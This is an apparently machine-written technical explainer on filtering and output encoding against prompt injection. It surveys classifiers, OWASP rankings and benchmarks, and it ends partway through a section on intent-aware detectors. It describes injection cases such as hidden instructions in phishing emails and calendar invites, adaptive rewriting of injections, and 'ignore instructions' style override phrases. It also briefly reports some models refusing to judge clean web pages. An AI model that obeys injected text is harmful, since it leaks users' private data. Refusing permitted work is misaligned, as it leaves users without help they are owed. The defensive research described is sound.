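# Context-aware filtering and output encoding for language-model applications

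## Where filters and encoding sit in a language-model application

A language-model application is a program that sends text to a large language model and acts on the text that comes back. Examples include customer-support chatbots, coding tools and assistants that sort email. In all of them, anyone who can add text to the model's input can try to steer the model, and the program may then leak private data or do something nobody asked for. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator or user did not intend.

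Developers can place defences before and after the model. Input filters check text before the model acts on it. Many are classifiers, models that assign a score or label to a text, which the filter uses to decide whether to block it. Output filters can block the model's output or remove part of it before delivery. Output encoding rewrites characters so that a browser or database treats the output as data, not code. Sanitisation removes the dangerous parts and leaves the rest active, so it might remove scripts but keep bold text. Validation accepts an output only if it meets a stated rule, such as that every recipient must be on an approved list.

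### One request, from inbox to sink

Suppose an employee asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's inbox. The assistant can search the mailbox and send messages. One unread message looks like an ordinary invoice, but it also contains text that the mail program does not display, with instructions to find a confidential message and send its contents to an outside address.

The application starts with a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, and adds the employee's request. It then fetches the unread mail and adds that to the model's context, the text from which the model produces its output. The output may be prose, such as the summary, or a tool call, which is a structured request for software to do something, such as send an email. Ordinary code carries the output to its sink, the place where a system finally interprets it. The sink is the web page on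 the employee's screen for the summary and the mail server for the tool call. The result of a tool call often goes back into the context and the model runs again, so a single request can repeat this loop many times.

| Point on the path | What can stand there | In the inbox example |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | Input filter | Finds nothing, because the request is harmless |
| Retrieved text | Input filter, removal of hidden text | Could stop the invoice before the model processes it |
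| Assembly of the prompt | Marks that set outside content apart | Tags around each email |
| Model's reply | Output filter, encoding, sanitisation | Keeps scripts and unwanted image links out of the summary |
| Tool call | Validation of the action and its arguments | Refuses a recipient the employee never named |
| Tool result | Input filter again | Checks any further mail the assistant fetches mid-task |

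The invoice is an indirect injection because it arrives in content the model reads, whereas a direct injection arrives in the user's own message. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* illustrates the direct kind with an attacker who prompts a support chatbot to query private data and send emails. Its example of the indirect kind is a summariser that leaks a private conversation after processing a web page containing malicious instructions. A jailbreak is a prompt by which the user gets a model to produce content its developer has forbidden, though some writers call any direct injection a jailbreak. The distinction matters for filters because a jailbreak comes from the user, while the hostile text in the inbox comes from a stranger and the user is the victim.

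According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, published in October 2026, the security company Barracuda analysed a phishing campaign in which a message carried a lure for the human reader and hidden instructions for the assistant that summarises the inbox. The instructions could make the assistant present the message as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, so the article is evidence that such messages exist but weak evidence of how common they are.

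Private data can also leave through a tool call. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes how researchers at Miggo Security put instructions into the description of a calendar invitation. When the person they had invited asked Google's Gemini assistant an ordinary question about the day's meetings, Gemini wrote a summary of that person's private meetings into a new calendar event, which the attacker could read in many company set-ups. The user got a harmless reply, so a filter on the reply alone would have found nothing. This was a researchers' demonstration, and the flaw no longer works.

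### Two meanings of "context-aware"

Engineers use the phrase "context-aware" on both sides of the model and mean different things by it.

For an input filter, the context is the source of a text and the task the user has set. "Forward the contract to the legal department" is a normal request when an employee types it, but suspicious in a message from an unknown sender. If it appears in a message from the employee's manager, and the employee has told the assistant to deal with whatever the manager wants, it is hard to say what the filter should do. A filter that examines only the words cannot distinguish these cases, because the words are identical.

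An encoder's context is the sink, meaning the place where the output will be used. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* recommends "context-aware output encoding", such as HTML encoding for a web page or SQL escaping for a database query. The same entry lists system shells, file paths and email templates among the places where raw model output can do damage.

Encoding is ordinary deterministic code, and for a known sink an engineer can state what the correct result is. A filter that assesses intent is statistical, so it will sometimes block harmless text and sometimes pass hostile text. But encoding does nothing about intent. The attacker's address in a send-mail call is well formed, and escaping it doesn't change where the message goes. Some other check has to establish whether the employee wanted the message sent.

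### Why SQL injection has a cure and prompt injection does not

Security engineers faced a similar problem, SQL injection, long before language models. Programs query databases in a language called SQL, and a carelessly written program builds its query by pasting a visitor's input into the middle of a command. Input with the right punctuation can end the value early, so that the database runs the rest of the input as part of the command.

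The fix is a parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with an empty slot and supplies the visitor's input separately as the value for that slot, called a bound parameter. The database treats whatever the visitor typed as a value, so the input can't change the structure of the command.

A language model has no such slot. It receives the system prompt, the employee's request and the invoice as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, and predicts the next token from the whole sequence. Developers can put markers between the parts, and they can train the model to give their own instructions priority. But the markers are also tokens, and the model learns a tendency to respect them that its architecture does not enforce.

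The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* on 8 December 2025. In it, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argues that the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous because it leads developers to expect a similar cure. He thinks it "very possible" that prompt injection will never have one. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. The email assistant may send mail from the employee's account but the stranger who wrote the invoice may not, so the stranger tricks the assistant into sending it. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that with a language model they can only reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it does.

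David C therefore advises developers to put more effort into deterministic safeguards, rules in ordinary code that limit what the system can do, than into keeping malicious content away from the model. He quotes a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Under this rule, an assistant would lose its send-mail tool while summarising mail from strangers. David C is wary of deny-lists, filters that block known bad phrases, because attackers can endlessly reword the phrases. But he sees value in techniques that make injection harder, and in logging failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

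This argument is based on how models work and has no measurements behind it. It gives good reason to disbelieve any vendor who promises to stop prompt injection, but only testing can show how rarely a well-built filter fails. Parameterised queries also remain useful. When a model's output supplies a value for a database query, a bound parameter protects the database exactly as it would if a human visitor had supplied the value.

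Practitioners' opinions have moved in the same direction. Steve Wilson, who founded the best-known ranking of risks in this field, told the software-security company ReversingLabs that prompt injection at first seemed like SQL injection, a problem that enough care could largely prevent. He now considers it unavoidable.

### How OWASP ranks the risks

The non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes Wilson's ranking, the Top 10 for LLM Applications. In the 2025 edition, prompt injection ranked first and improper output handling (failing to encode, sanitise or validate what the model produces) ranked fifth. In the edition OWASP (2026) released in August, prompt injection is still first and improper output handling has dropped to tenth.

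Earlier editions of the OWASP LLM Top 10 relied on practitioners' votes alone. In the new edition, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10*, votes carried 75% of the weight and data from real incidents carried the other 25%. The project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and built classifiers to sort them. It used 6,639 of these incidents; the rest lacked enough detail. The project leads did not want one noisy year of data to overturn practitioners' judgement, but the 25% weight was still enough to move an entry when the votes and the incident data differed sharply.

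The divergence was extreme for prompt injection, which would not have made the list if OWASP had ranked by incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect": "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". That is plausible, but the count cannot confirm it, because it would be just as low if attackers had seldom tried or victims had not recognised the attacks. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by a security-testing vendor, concludes that the low count means the defences are working, which the data do not establish. The tally for each entry also depends on how the classifiers label incidents that fit more than one. A theft from the inbox, for example, would fit the entries for prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information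 and excessive agency (giving a system more power to act than it needs).

The fall of output handling in the ranking also needs careful interpretation. OWASP widened that entry in 2026 to include terminals that interpret control sequences in model output and programs that automatically fetch links the model has written. Advait Patel, a cloud-security engineer interviewed by ReversingLabs, called the drop "a relative move on a crowded list". Excessive agency rose from sixth to third, a change supported by both votes and incidents, so other entries had to move down. The ranking only orders concerns and doesn't measure how likely an attack is or whether a given filter or encoder would stop one.

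The 2026 list also limits its scope to the model as a component inside an application, and refers readers to a separate OWASP list for agents once the model has tools, memory and downstream consequences. An email assistant that only writes summaries falls under the 2026 list alone, but both lists apply if the assistant also has a tool for sending email.

### Injections on the public web

Researchers can partly measure how often people attempt injection by scanning public web pages. In April 2026 Google published *AI threats in the wild*, a search of Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly snapshots each hold two to three billion pages. The researchers first searched for familiar phrases of the "ignore instructions" type, but most hits were harmless research papers, educational posts and security articles about prompt injection. They then had a Gemini model classify each suspicious passage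 by its intent and by whether it fit the surrounding document, and people reviewed the results. The Gemini classification is context-aware filtering in the first of the two senses above.

The remaining injections were mostly crude. Google found pranks, hints to AI summarisers, attempts to promote a business in AI answers, and text meant to keep AI crawlers away. A small number aimed to steal data or destroy files, and the researchers saw no significant use of the advanced methods that security specialists had published in 2025. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not give the underlying counts. The scan left out most social media and could miss uncommon wording. It also covered archived web pages, not private inboxes, so it is only indirect evidence about email.

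In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl for 3,963 known phrases. Including results from two search engines for internet-connected servers, they found 31,206 matches. They validated these partly by grouping similar ones and partly by hand, and identified 15,387 real injections. About 70% of the injections were in parts of a page that a browser does not display. Many came from site owners who wanted to identify AI bots or protect their content, so "injection" here includes many cases that few people would call attacks.

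Their figures also illustrate the false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that a filter wrongly flags. In the Common Crawl portion, the phrase search flagged 20,350 pages, of which 9,676 held a real injection and 10,674 were false alarms. Across 1.2 billion pages, the false positive rate was only about nine in a million, but more than half of the flagged pages were harmless because injections are so rare on the web. Email filters have the same problem. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages will hold back about two a day for someone who receives 200, and on most days there may be no attack to catch.

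Khodayari and colleagues then tested the injections in 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages. Compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models that received a page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. Converting a page to plain text apparently removes cues that help a model treat a passage as part of the page. The injections were found in the wild and were mostly stock phrases, so these rates would not apply to injections written for one particular assistant.

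### Measuring a defence

Compliance rates of this kind are a form of attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. To compare defences, researchers need to test them on the same tasks and attacks, and for assistants with tools the usual choice is AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It simulates four working environments: an office workspace with email, calendar and files, a Slack messaging account, a travel agency and a bank. The agent gets a user task, such as counting the day's appointments, and calls tools to carry it out. In the data those tools return, the benchmark plants text meant to make the agent carry out an injection task. One such task in the workspace is to send a security code to the attacker's email address, which is nearly the same as the inbox example.

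The first version has 97 user tasks. Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same environment yields the security cases:

40 × 6 (workspace) + 21 × 5 (Slack) + 20 × 7 (travel) + 16 × 9 (banking) = 629.

After each run, ordinary code checks the state of the environment, for instance whether an email was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model for this check because an injection that worked on the agent might also work on the model checking it.

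AgentDojo reports three numbers. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task without any harmful side effect. The targeted attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. This last number is misleading on its own, because an assistant that refuses to open any email is safe from the invoice attack but useless. In the 2024 tests, the more capable models were often easier to attack, perhaps because the weaker ones failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's.

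Those models are long obsolete, but the benchmark is still in use. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives the number of pairings as over 900, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 newer models in all four environments.

A low attack success rate can still mislead if the attacks are a fixed list. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops any specific attack but has no general strength. A real attacker whose first invoice fails can revise it in response to the defence and send another, which is called an adaptive attack. Even repetition alone helps the attacker: if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Because attackers can adapt, AgentDojo lets researchers add new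 attacks to the original set. Debenedetti and colleagues also sometimes score a collection of attacks together, counting a security case as lost if any of them succeeds. This approximates an attacker who picks the best attack for each target.

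## Classifiers that scan incoming text for injected instructions

Most input filters for retrieved text, such as an invoice containing injected instructions, normalise the text, split it into chunks, score each chunk, combine the scores, apply a threshold, and respond by blocking, stripping or warning. Every step loses some information, which can let attacks through.

### From raw text to a verdict

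Normalising means rewriting text into a standard form so that trivial variations cannot disguise a known attack. A filter might remove invisible characters, collapse repeated spaces or reduce a web page to plain text. Meta built some of this into Prompt Guard 2, a pair of small classifiers that developers can download. According to Meta's model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, their tokeniser (the component that cuts text into tokens) resists attempts to break words up with extra spaces. But normalising can delete evidence. If the filter reduces the invoice to plain text, it loses the formatting that hid the instructions from the employee, and that concealment was a good reason for suspicion. The filter may also end up checking a different version of the text from the one the assistant's model later processes.

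Small classifiers accept only short inputs, so the filter has to split long documents. Prompt Guard 2 accepts 512 tokens, roughly 400 words of English, and Meta advises developers to scan the segments of a longer text in parallel. This step is easy to omit. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) released another small classifier in *PIGuard*, and their example code cuts off long input at the limit, so the classifier would never score an instruction near the end of a long email.

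Splitting can hide an attack. If a boundary falls in the middle of the invoice's hidden instructions, one chunk mentions a confidential message, the next contains an email address, and neither looks hostile alone. Overlapping the chunks mostly fixes this. If 512-token chunks start every 256 tokens, any instruction of up to 256 tokens fits entirely within at least one chunk. But the classifier then has to scan 39 chunks for a 10,000-token document instead of 20. Overlap doesn't help when the parts of an instruction are pages apart.

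The classifier then scores each chunk by how closely it resembles the attacks in the training data. It scores each chunk separately, so it can't use context from other chunks, such as an earlier sentence that introduces the passage as a quotation in a security newsletter. Some detectors take the user's request as a second input, but the others score the chunk without it.

Filters commonly use the highest chunk score as the score of the whole document. An average would be worse, because one hostile sentence in a long document would barely raise it. But using the maximum causes more false alarms on longer documents. If each chunk of a harmless document had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a document of 20 chunks would trigger one with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. A false positive rate measured on single sentences is therefore a poor estimate of the rate on contracts or web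 pages.

The threshold turns the score into a yes or no, so the result doesn't show how far the score was from the threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text. Developers usually choose it using labelled examples that they kept out of training.

When the classifier flags a document, the filter can drop the whole document. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta framework that does this with flagged web pages, so the user loses any legitimate content in them. Removing only the highest-scoring chunks keeps the rest of the document but may leave part of the injected instruction behind. Adding a warning keeps the whole document but only works if someone heeds it.

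### Rules, small classifiers and large models as judges

The scoring step can use pattern rules, a small classifier or a large model. Pattern rules are regular expressions, which match particular strings of characters. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) tested the rules of his own open-source filter on 8,276 attacks from three published collections. The rules caught about 92% of attacks that openly told the model to disregard its instructions and about 99% of attempts to steal data, but only 35–45% of subtler indirect injections without such wording. The overall detection rate ranged from 55.2% to 85.2% across the collections, so a single rate mostly reflects the mix of attacks tested.

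Developers make a fine-tuned classifier by training a small general language model further on labelled examples of attacks and harmless text. *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak filters, concludes that these classifiers generalise better to new attacks than rules do. Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard both build on DeBERTa, a family of small models from Microsoft.

A large model can also act as a judge. The developer writes a detection policy in a prompt, adds the document and asks whether it contains injected instructions. The judge can process a long page at once and relate a passage to its surroundings, but it is slower and far more expensive. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of checking 1,000 web pages at $18.95 to $180.61 for frontier models and about $0.18 for the paper's own small detector on a rented graphics processor. Injections can also target the judge,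 a risk that Chennabasappa and colleagues acknowledge for their own large-model monitor.

| Detector | What it can process | Time per check | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | Text of any length, but only wording someone has anticipated | Very short | Close to nothing |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger model | 512 tokens, eight tested languages | 92.4 ms | $0.04 per million tokens if hosted |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller model | 512 tokens, weaker outside English | 19.3 ms | Lower still |
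| PIGuard | 512 tokens | 15.3 ms | The developer's own hardware |
| GPT-4o as judge, in 2024 | Long documents and a written policy | 7,907 ms | Charged per token |

The hosted price comes from the page *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* by Groq, a company that runs models for others. At that price, scanning 1,000 documents of 10,000 tokens each would cost $0.40, or about twice that if the chunks overlap by half. The times come from different machines, so only large differences between them are informative.

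### What Prompt Guard 2 looks for

The first Prompt Guard had two labels, one for jailbreaks and one for injections. Its card in Microsoft's model catalogue, *Prompt Guard 86M*, advised developers to filter user prompts only for jailbreaks but to filter third-party text for both, because nobody expects third-party text to contain anything that looks like a prompt. This was a simple way to account for a text's source.

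Meta dropped the injection label in the second version. Chennabasappa and colleagues explain that the broader label caused too many false positives when the classifier had no information about the user's intent or the application's purpose. Prompt Guard 2 flags only explicit attempts to override earlier instructions. This is a serious limit for the email assistant, because the classifier isn't meant to detect an invoice that contains only a polite request to forward a document.

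Within this narrower scope, the larger second model catches 97.5% of attacks in Meta's private English test at a false positive rate of 1%, up from 21.2% for the first version. The first version still scored 0.987 on a common summary measure, the area under the curve, which is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless text. A detector can rank almost all such pairs correctly and still perform poorly at the strict thresholds that real applications need.

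Chennabasappa and colleagues also replayed recorded AgentDojo runs from ten agent models and counted an attack as stopped if Prompt Guard 2 flagged it. The attack success rate fell from 17.6% to 7.5%, while utility fell from 47.7% to 47.0%. Every attack in these recordings used the same template, which presents the injection as an important message, and Chennabasappa and colleagues acknowledge that this is a narrow class of attack. Meta ran both tests on its own product. In the product's model card, Meta also warns that attackers may develop methods specifically to get past the classifier.

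### Where the training labels come from

The PIGuard researchers combined 20 public datasets, some of ordinary requests and some of known attacks. Attacks in formats such as spreadsheets were rare, so they had a language model write extra examples in 17 formats, including email, web pages and log files. The final set contained 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections, including 435 written by the language model. Meta likewise mixed public data with synthetic injections for Prompt Guard 2, and added attacks that testers had used against earlier versions.

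Taking harmless texts and attacks from separate collections is convenient but risky. If the harmless texts are mostly cooking questions and the attacks mostly mention system prompts, a classifier can score well by recognising topics and words. In *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) instead generated training examples to fit an application's context. They report far fewer missed attacks and false alarms on their own test sets.

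### Over-defence and the NotInject test

Over-defence is a classifier's tendency to flag harmless text because it contains words common in attacks. For example, a classifier may flag a programmer's question about whether to ignore a compiler warning. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024), the first version of the PIGuard paper, introduced a test set called NotInject to measure the problem.

They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless requests, and picked out those that ranked much higher among the attacks. A language model and then three people with security expertise removed irrelevant words, which left 113 trigger words. The language model GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless texts, a third of them with one trigger word each, a third with two and a third with three. Li and Liu reviewed these by hand. They tested the detectors on NotInject, on ordinary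 harmless text and on real attacks:

| Detector | NotInject texts correctly passed | Ordinary harmless texts correctly passed | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Prompt Guard | 0.9% | 26.8% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 56.6% | 86.2% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 87.6% | 90.9% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.7% | 95.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 86.7% | 90.8% | 79.1% |
| PIGuard | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |

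The first Prompt Guard flagged 336 of the 339 harmless texts. Because NotInject contains no attacks, a detector that never flags anything would score 100%, although Li and Liu describe 50% as random guessing. Llama Guard 3 scores close to 100% but misses most attacks, so the NotInject column is of little use without the last column.

PIGuard gets its result from an extra round of training. Li and Liu first trained an ordinary classifier, then fed it every token in its vocabulary one at a time. A single token cannot be an attack, so any token the classifier flagged revealed a bias. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts around those tokens, then retrained the classifier from scratch with the new texts included. The share of NotInject texts correctly passed rose from 64.3% to 87.3%, and detection of attacks rose from 76.0% to 77.4%. Continuing to train the old classifier on the new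 texts reached only 68.1% on NotInject.

PIGuard's gain may be smaller on trigger words in text that people wrote, because the same language model wrote both the 1,000 training texts and NotInject, in each case building harmless texts around one, two or three suspicious words. PIGuard also still wrongly flags 43 of the 339 NotInject texts and about 14% of the ordinary ones. Li and colleagues describe it as 30.4% better than the best existing model, but that figure is a relative lead in average accuracy over open-source detectors. GPT-4o had a higher average than PIGuard in the 2024 comparison.

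Munirathinam's pattern rules did surprisingly well, flagging only 0.9% of NotInject, presumably because they match whole phrases rather than single words. When he added a component that recognises rewordings of known attacks, the figure rose to 3.8%. Models trained to resist injection can also reject harmless text. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that inserting one trigger token could increase false refusals by up to 50%.

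### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose 1 document in 10,000 is malicious, and a detector catches 95% of malicious documents with a false positive rate of 1%. Among a million documents, 100 are malicious and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless documents, which is 9,999. The share of alarms that are right is

95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%.

If the filter blocks every flagged document, users lose about 105 harmless documents for each attack it stops. Detecting every attack would raise the share of flagged documents that are attacks to only 0.99%. Lowering the false positive rate matters much more, but for half of the flagged documents to be attacks, that rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one harmless document in 10,500. Few published tests are large enough to confirm such a rate. NotInject, for example, has 339 texts, and a detector that good would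 probably flag none of them.

Even after a second check, most alarms can still be false. Suppose the flagged documents go to a large model that catches 96% of attacks and wrongly flags 15% of harmless texts, roughly what GPT-6 Astra achieved on BrowseSafe++. About 91 real attacks and 1,500 false alarms would remain, so just under 6% of alarms would be correct. This estimate optimistically assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes.

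Matching the response to the score makes more sense. Scores above a very high threshold can trigger blocking, and scores above a lower one can trigger a minor, reversible restriction. The email assistant could lose its send-mail tool for the rest of the task, or ask the employee to confirm each outgoing message. A false alarm would then mean an extra click instead of a lost invoice. The right setting also depends on where the text comes from. If 1 in 100 messages from unknown senders were malicious, about half of the same detector's alarms would be correct, and quarantining flagged messages could be reasonable.

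### BrowseSafe++

Most of the tests so far used attacks that researchers wrote, which may differ from those on real websites. BrowseSafe++, which appeared in October 2026, consists mainly of real attacks. Chen and colleagues, several of whom work at Perplexity, started from web pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. An automated classifier had flagged about 603,000 of these pages, and a search for 25 suspicious patterns found more.

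After removing duplicates, Chen and colleagues had 1,092,957 candidate pages. Three large models voted twice on each page, and the researchers kept it only if at least four of the six votes were that it contained an injection. Only 58,036 pages, or 5.3%, passed. Even if all of them had come from the classifier, the vote would have confirmed only about one in ten of its alarms, which is consistent with the arithmetic above.

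To protect privacy, a language model replaced names and other identifying details on each page. The researchers then inserted the original injection, unchanged, into the rewritten page and kept a clean copy as a control. The benchmark has 38,675 of these pairs, 32,187 with injections from live websites and 6,488 with injections from an earlier benchmark, BrowseSafe. News pages and blogs are the largest group, followed by shared documents and forums, and 1,355 pairs are emails. The pages cover about 80 languages, many with only a few examples. English appears on 29,999 pages and in 34,457 injections. In 24.4% of pairs, the injection shares no language with the page, usually because an English injection is on a non-English page.

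Browser agents differ in what they process, so each page comes in four views: the HTML source, a Markdown version (plain text with light formatting marks), the accessibility tree (the outline that browsers build for screen readers) and a screenshot. Chen and colleagues tested 16 existing models on 9,175 pairs kept out of training, and trained their own detectors, BrowseSafe-Guard, on the other 29,500. The detection rates in the table are calculated from the accuracy and false positive rates they report.

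| Detector (detection rate / false positive rate) | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.0% / 1.4% | 93.8% / 7.4% | 91.9% / 5.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.5% / 14.3% | 96.7% / 15.1% | 96.1% / 13.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.6% / 21.0% | 97.1% / 21.2% | 96.8% / 19.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 80% / 4.0% | about 77% / 3.8% | about 77% / 4.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.9% / 1.4% | 16.0% / 6.5% | 13.7% / 4.7% |

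The large models either flag many harmless pages or miss many attacks. Some also refuse to judge pages. Claude Fable 5.1 refused between 25% and 30% of them, including 18% of the clean ones in HTML. BrowseSafe-Guard catches slightly fewer attacks than GPT-6 Astra when pages are formatted as Markdown or accessibility trees, but it raises less than half as many false alarms. It is also much smaller, with 0.8 billion parameters.

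Its training uses the pairs directly. For an attacked page x⁺ and its clean control x⁻, with f as the detector's score, training minimises

½ [BCE(f(x⁺), 1) + BCE(f(x⁻), 0)] + λ · softplus(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻)).

The first part is binary cross-entropy (BCE), an ordinary classification penalty that grows as the score moves away from the correct label, which is 1 for an attack and 0 for a clean page. The second part compares the two pages using softplus(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ), which is close to zero when z is very negative and grows steadily when z is positive. This penalty therefore shrinks as the attacked page's score rises above the control's, and m, set to 0.5, is the target gap. The weight λ is 0.75. Because the two pages differ only in the injection, learning topics or page layouts doesn't help the detector tell them apart.

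At a stricter threshold, BrowseSafe-Guard's false positive rate falls to 0.83% for HTML, 0.88% for Markdown and 1.24% for the accessibility tree. The detection rate stays at about 97% for HTML but drops to roughly 84% for Markdown and the accessibility tree. If 1 page in 10,000 contained an injection, about 1.2% of the HTML pages it flagged would actually contain one.

These figures somewhat favour BrowseSafe-Guard, because its training and test pages went through the same pipeline, while the other models received only a general detection prompt. The collection could include only injections that the original classifier or the pattern search had caught, so the hardest cases may be absent. Large models supplied the labels, and one of them, GPT-5.5, was also among the models tested. On the other hand, the clean pages are copies of pages that had attracted an injection, so false alarms could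 be rarer on ordinary pages.

### Why the verdict depends on the view

Converting a page can remove an injection. For example, a comment in the HTML source never appears in a screenshot. Chen and colleagues ruled out this explanation by checking that each injection survived in all four views, and moving it elsewhere on the page if it didn't. This may partly explain why only about 8% of their injections are in parts of a page that a browser doesn't display, compared with about 70% in the web search by Khodayari and colleagues.

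Detection still fell in Markdown, by 14 to 16 percentage points for injections that assign the model a new role, advertise tools or override preferences, but by only about 4 points for open commands to ignore previous instructions. This is likely because Markdown, like plain text in the tests by Khodayari and colleagues, drops cues about where a passage belongs. A subtler injection may stand out only because it is in an odd place, while an open command is suspicious anywhere. The chunks also change, since the same passage has different surrounding text in each view.

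Detection rates differ even more with screenshots. GPT-5.4 nano caught about 90% of attacks in the accessibility tree but only about 25% in screenshots. The image version of BrowseSafe-Guard caught about 93%, with a false positive rate of 6.1%.

A filter should scan the same view of the text that the agent's model will process, with a threshold chosen for that view. Scanning several views and raising an alarm if any of them looks hostile catches more injections. For the small model GPT-OSS 20B, detection rose from 73.7% in its best single view to 87.7% across three. But each extra view adds another chance of a false alarm.

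### When the attacker revises the injection

Chen and colleagues also ran 15 of the models as agents on the attacked pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged that page when asked only to classify it. A separate detection step can therefore stop attacks that a model can detect but would still follow as an agent.

BrowseSafe-Adapt tests how much protection remains against an adaptive attack. It runs an agent in a sandbox, a closed test environment with synthetic private data, on a page with a real injection. If the injection fails, one language model examines the run to find out why, another rewrites the injection, and the agent starts again from the same state, for up to 64 attempts. Across seven agents and 1,024 tasks, the original injections succeeded in 0.5% to 4.0% of tasks. After revision, success rates ranged from 30.7% against Claude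 Sonnet 5 to 95.4% against Kimi K2.

They then placed BrowseSafe-Guard in front of one agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The detector blocked 94.5% of the pages with original injections, but the attacks that followed were much harder to stop:

| | Without the detector | With BrowseSafe-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, original injection | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Attack success within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
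| Attack success within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 97.9% | 91.2% |

Of the 862 successful attacks against the protected agent, 848 used a page that passed the detector. In the other 14, the detector blocked the page but the attack still succeeded, for instance because the attacker aimed to disrupt the task. The detector was more useful against attacks that had to change something in the environment, whose success rate fell from 82.1% to 66.7%.

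BrowseSafe-Adapt is a demanding test because it lets the attacker inspect the assistant's run and reset it 64 times, which a stranger who sends an invoice normally cannot do. An attacker who gets only a few tries would do worse. Still, the detector protected against revised injections much less well than its good score on fixed ones suggested. Attackers outside the laboratory also change their methods. In Perplexity's data, injections that assign the model a new role grew from 21% of distinct injections at the end of 2025 to 35% in the third quarter of 2026, so a detector trained on last year's attacks will gradually become less effective.

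## Detectors that compare text with what the user asked for

A classifier that receives only the text of an email can decide whether the email contains an instruction, but that is a poor guide to whether it contains an attack, because harmless documents often contain instructions too. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a writing assistant whose grammar-checking tool returns advice such as "use active voice for clarity". The user wants the assistant to follow this instruction, but an injected one can be just as polite and ordinary.

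Detectors that lack the user's request tend to flag too much or too little. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested a range of them on harmless tool outputs and found false positive rates from 0% to over 90%. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of the harmless outputs in AgentDojo, enough to stop 69.1% of the tasks, although it flagged only 1.2% of ordinary emails. The flagged outputs contained no instructions; a typical one was a password confirmation. Prompt Guard 2, which has a deliberately narrow scope, flagged almost none of the harmless outputs. But in tests by Jia and colleagues, it missed 70% to 100% of injected tool outputs, depending on the subject area.

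### One sentence in two emails

Suppose an employee receives two emails that each contain the sentence "Please reply with the guest list and a contact number." One is from a restaurant where the employee has booked a dinner for Friday, and the other is from a stranger.

If the employee has told the assistant to give the restaurant whatever it needs, the sentence in the restaurant's email is part of the task, and the assistant should reply. The same sentence in the stranger's email is an attempt to obtain private data. If the employee has only asked for a summary of the inbox, the assistant should mention both emails and reply to neither. The restaurant's email still isn't an attack, but the employee hasn't asked the assistant to send the guest list.

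DataSentinel and AlignSentinel examine the text before the agent acts, while MELON and AlignmentCheck examine the action the agent is about to take.

### DataSentinel: a test instruction with a known answer

*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) checks whether a text can divert a model from a simple job. The defender chooses a random seven-character key and prompts a separate detection model to repeat it while ignoring the text that follows, and the filter then appends the email. If the model's output contains the key, the email passes. Otherwise, the filter treats the email as contaminated, because something in it presumably diverted the model.

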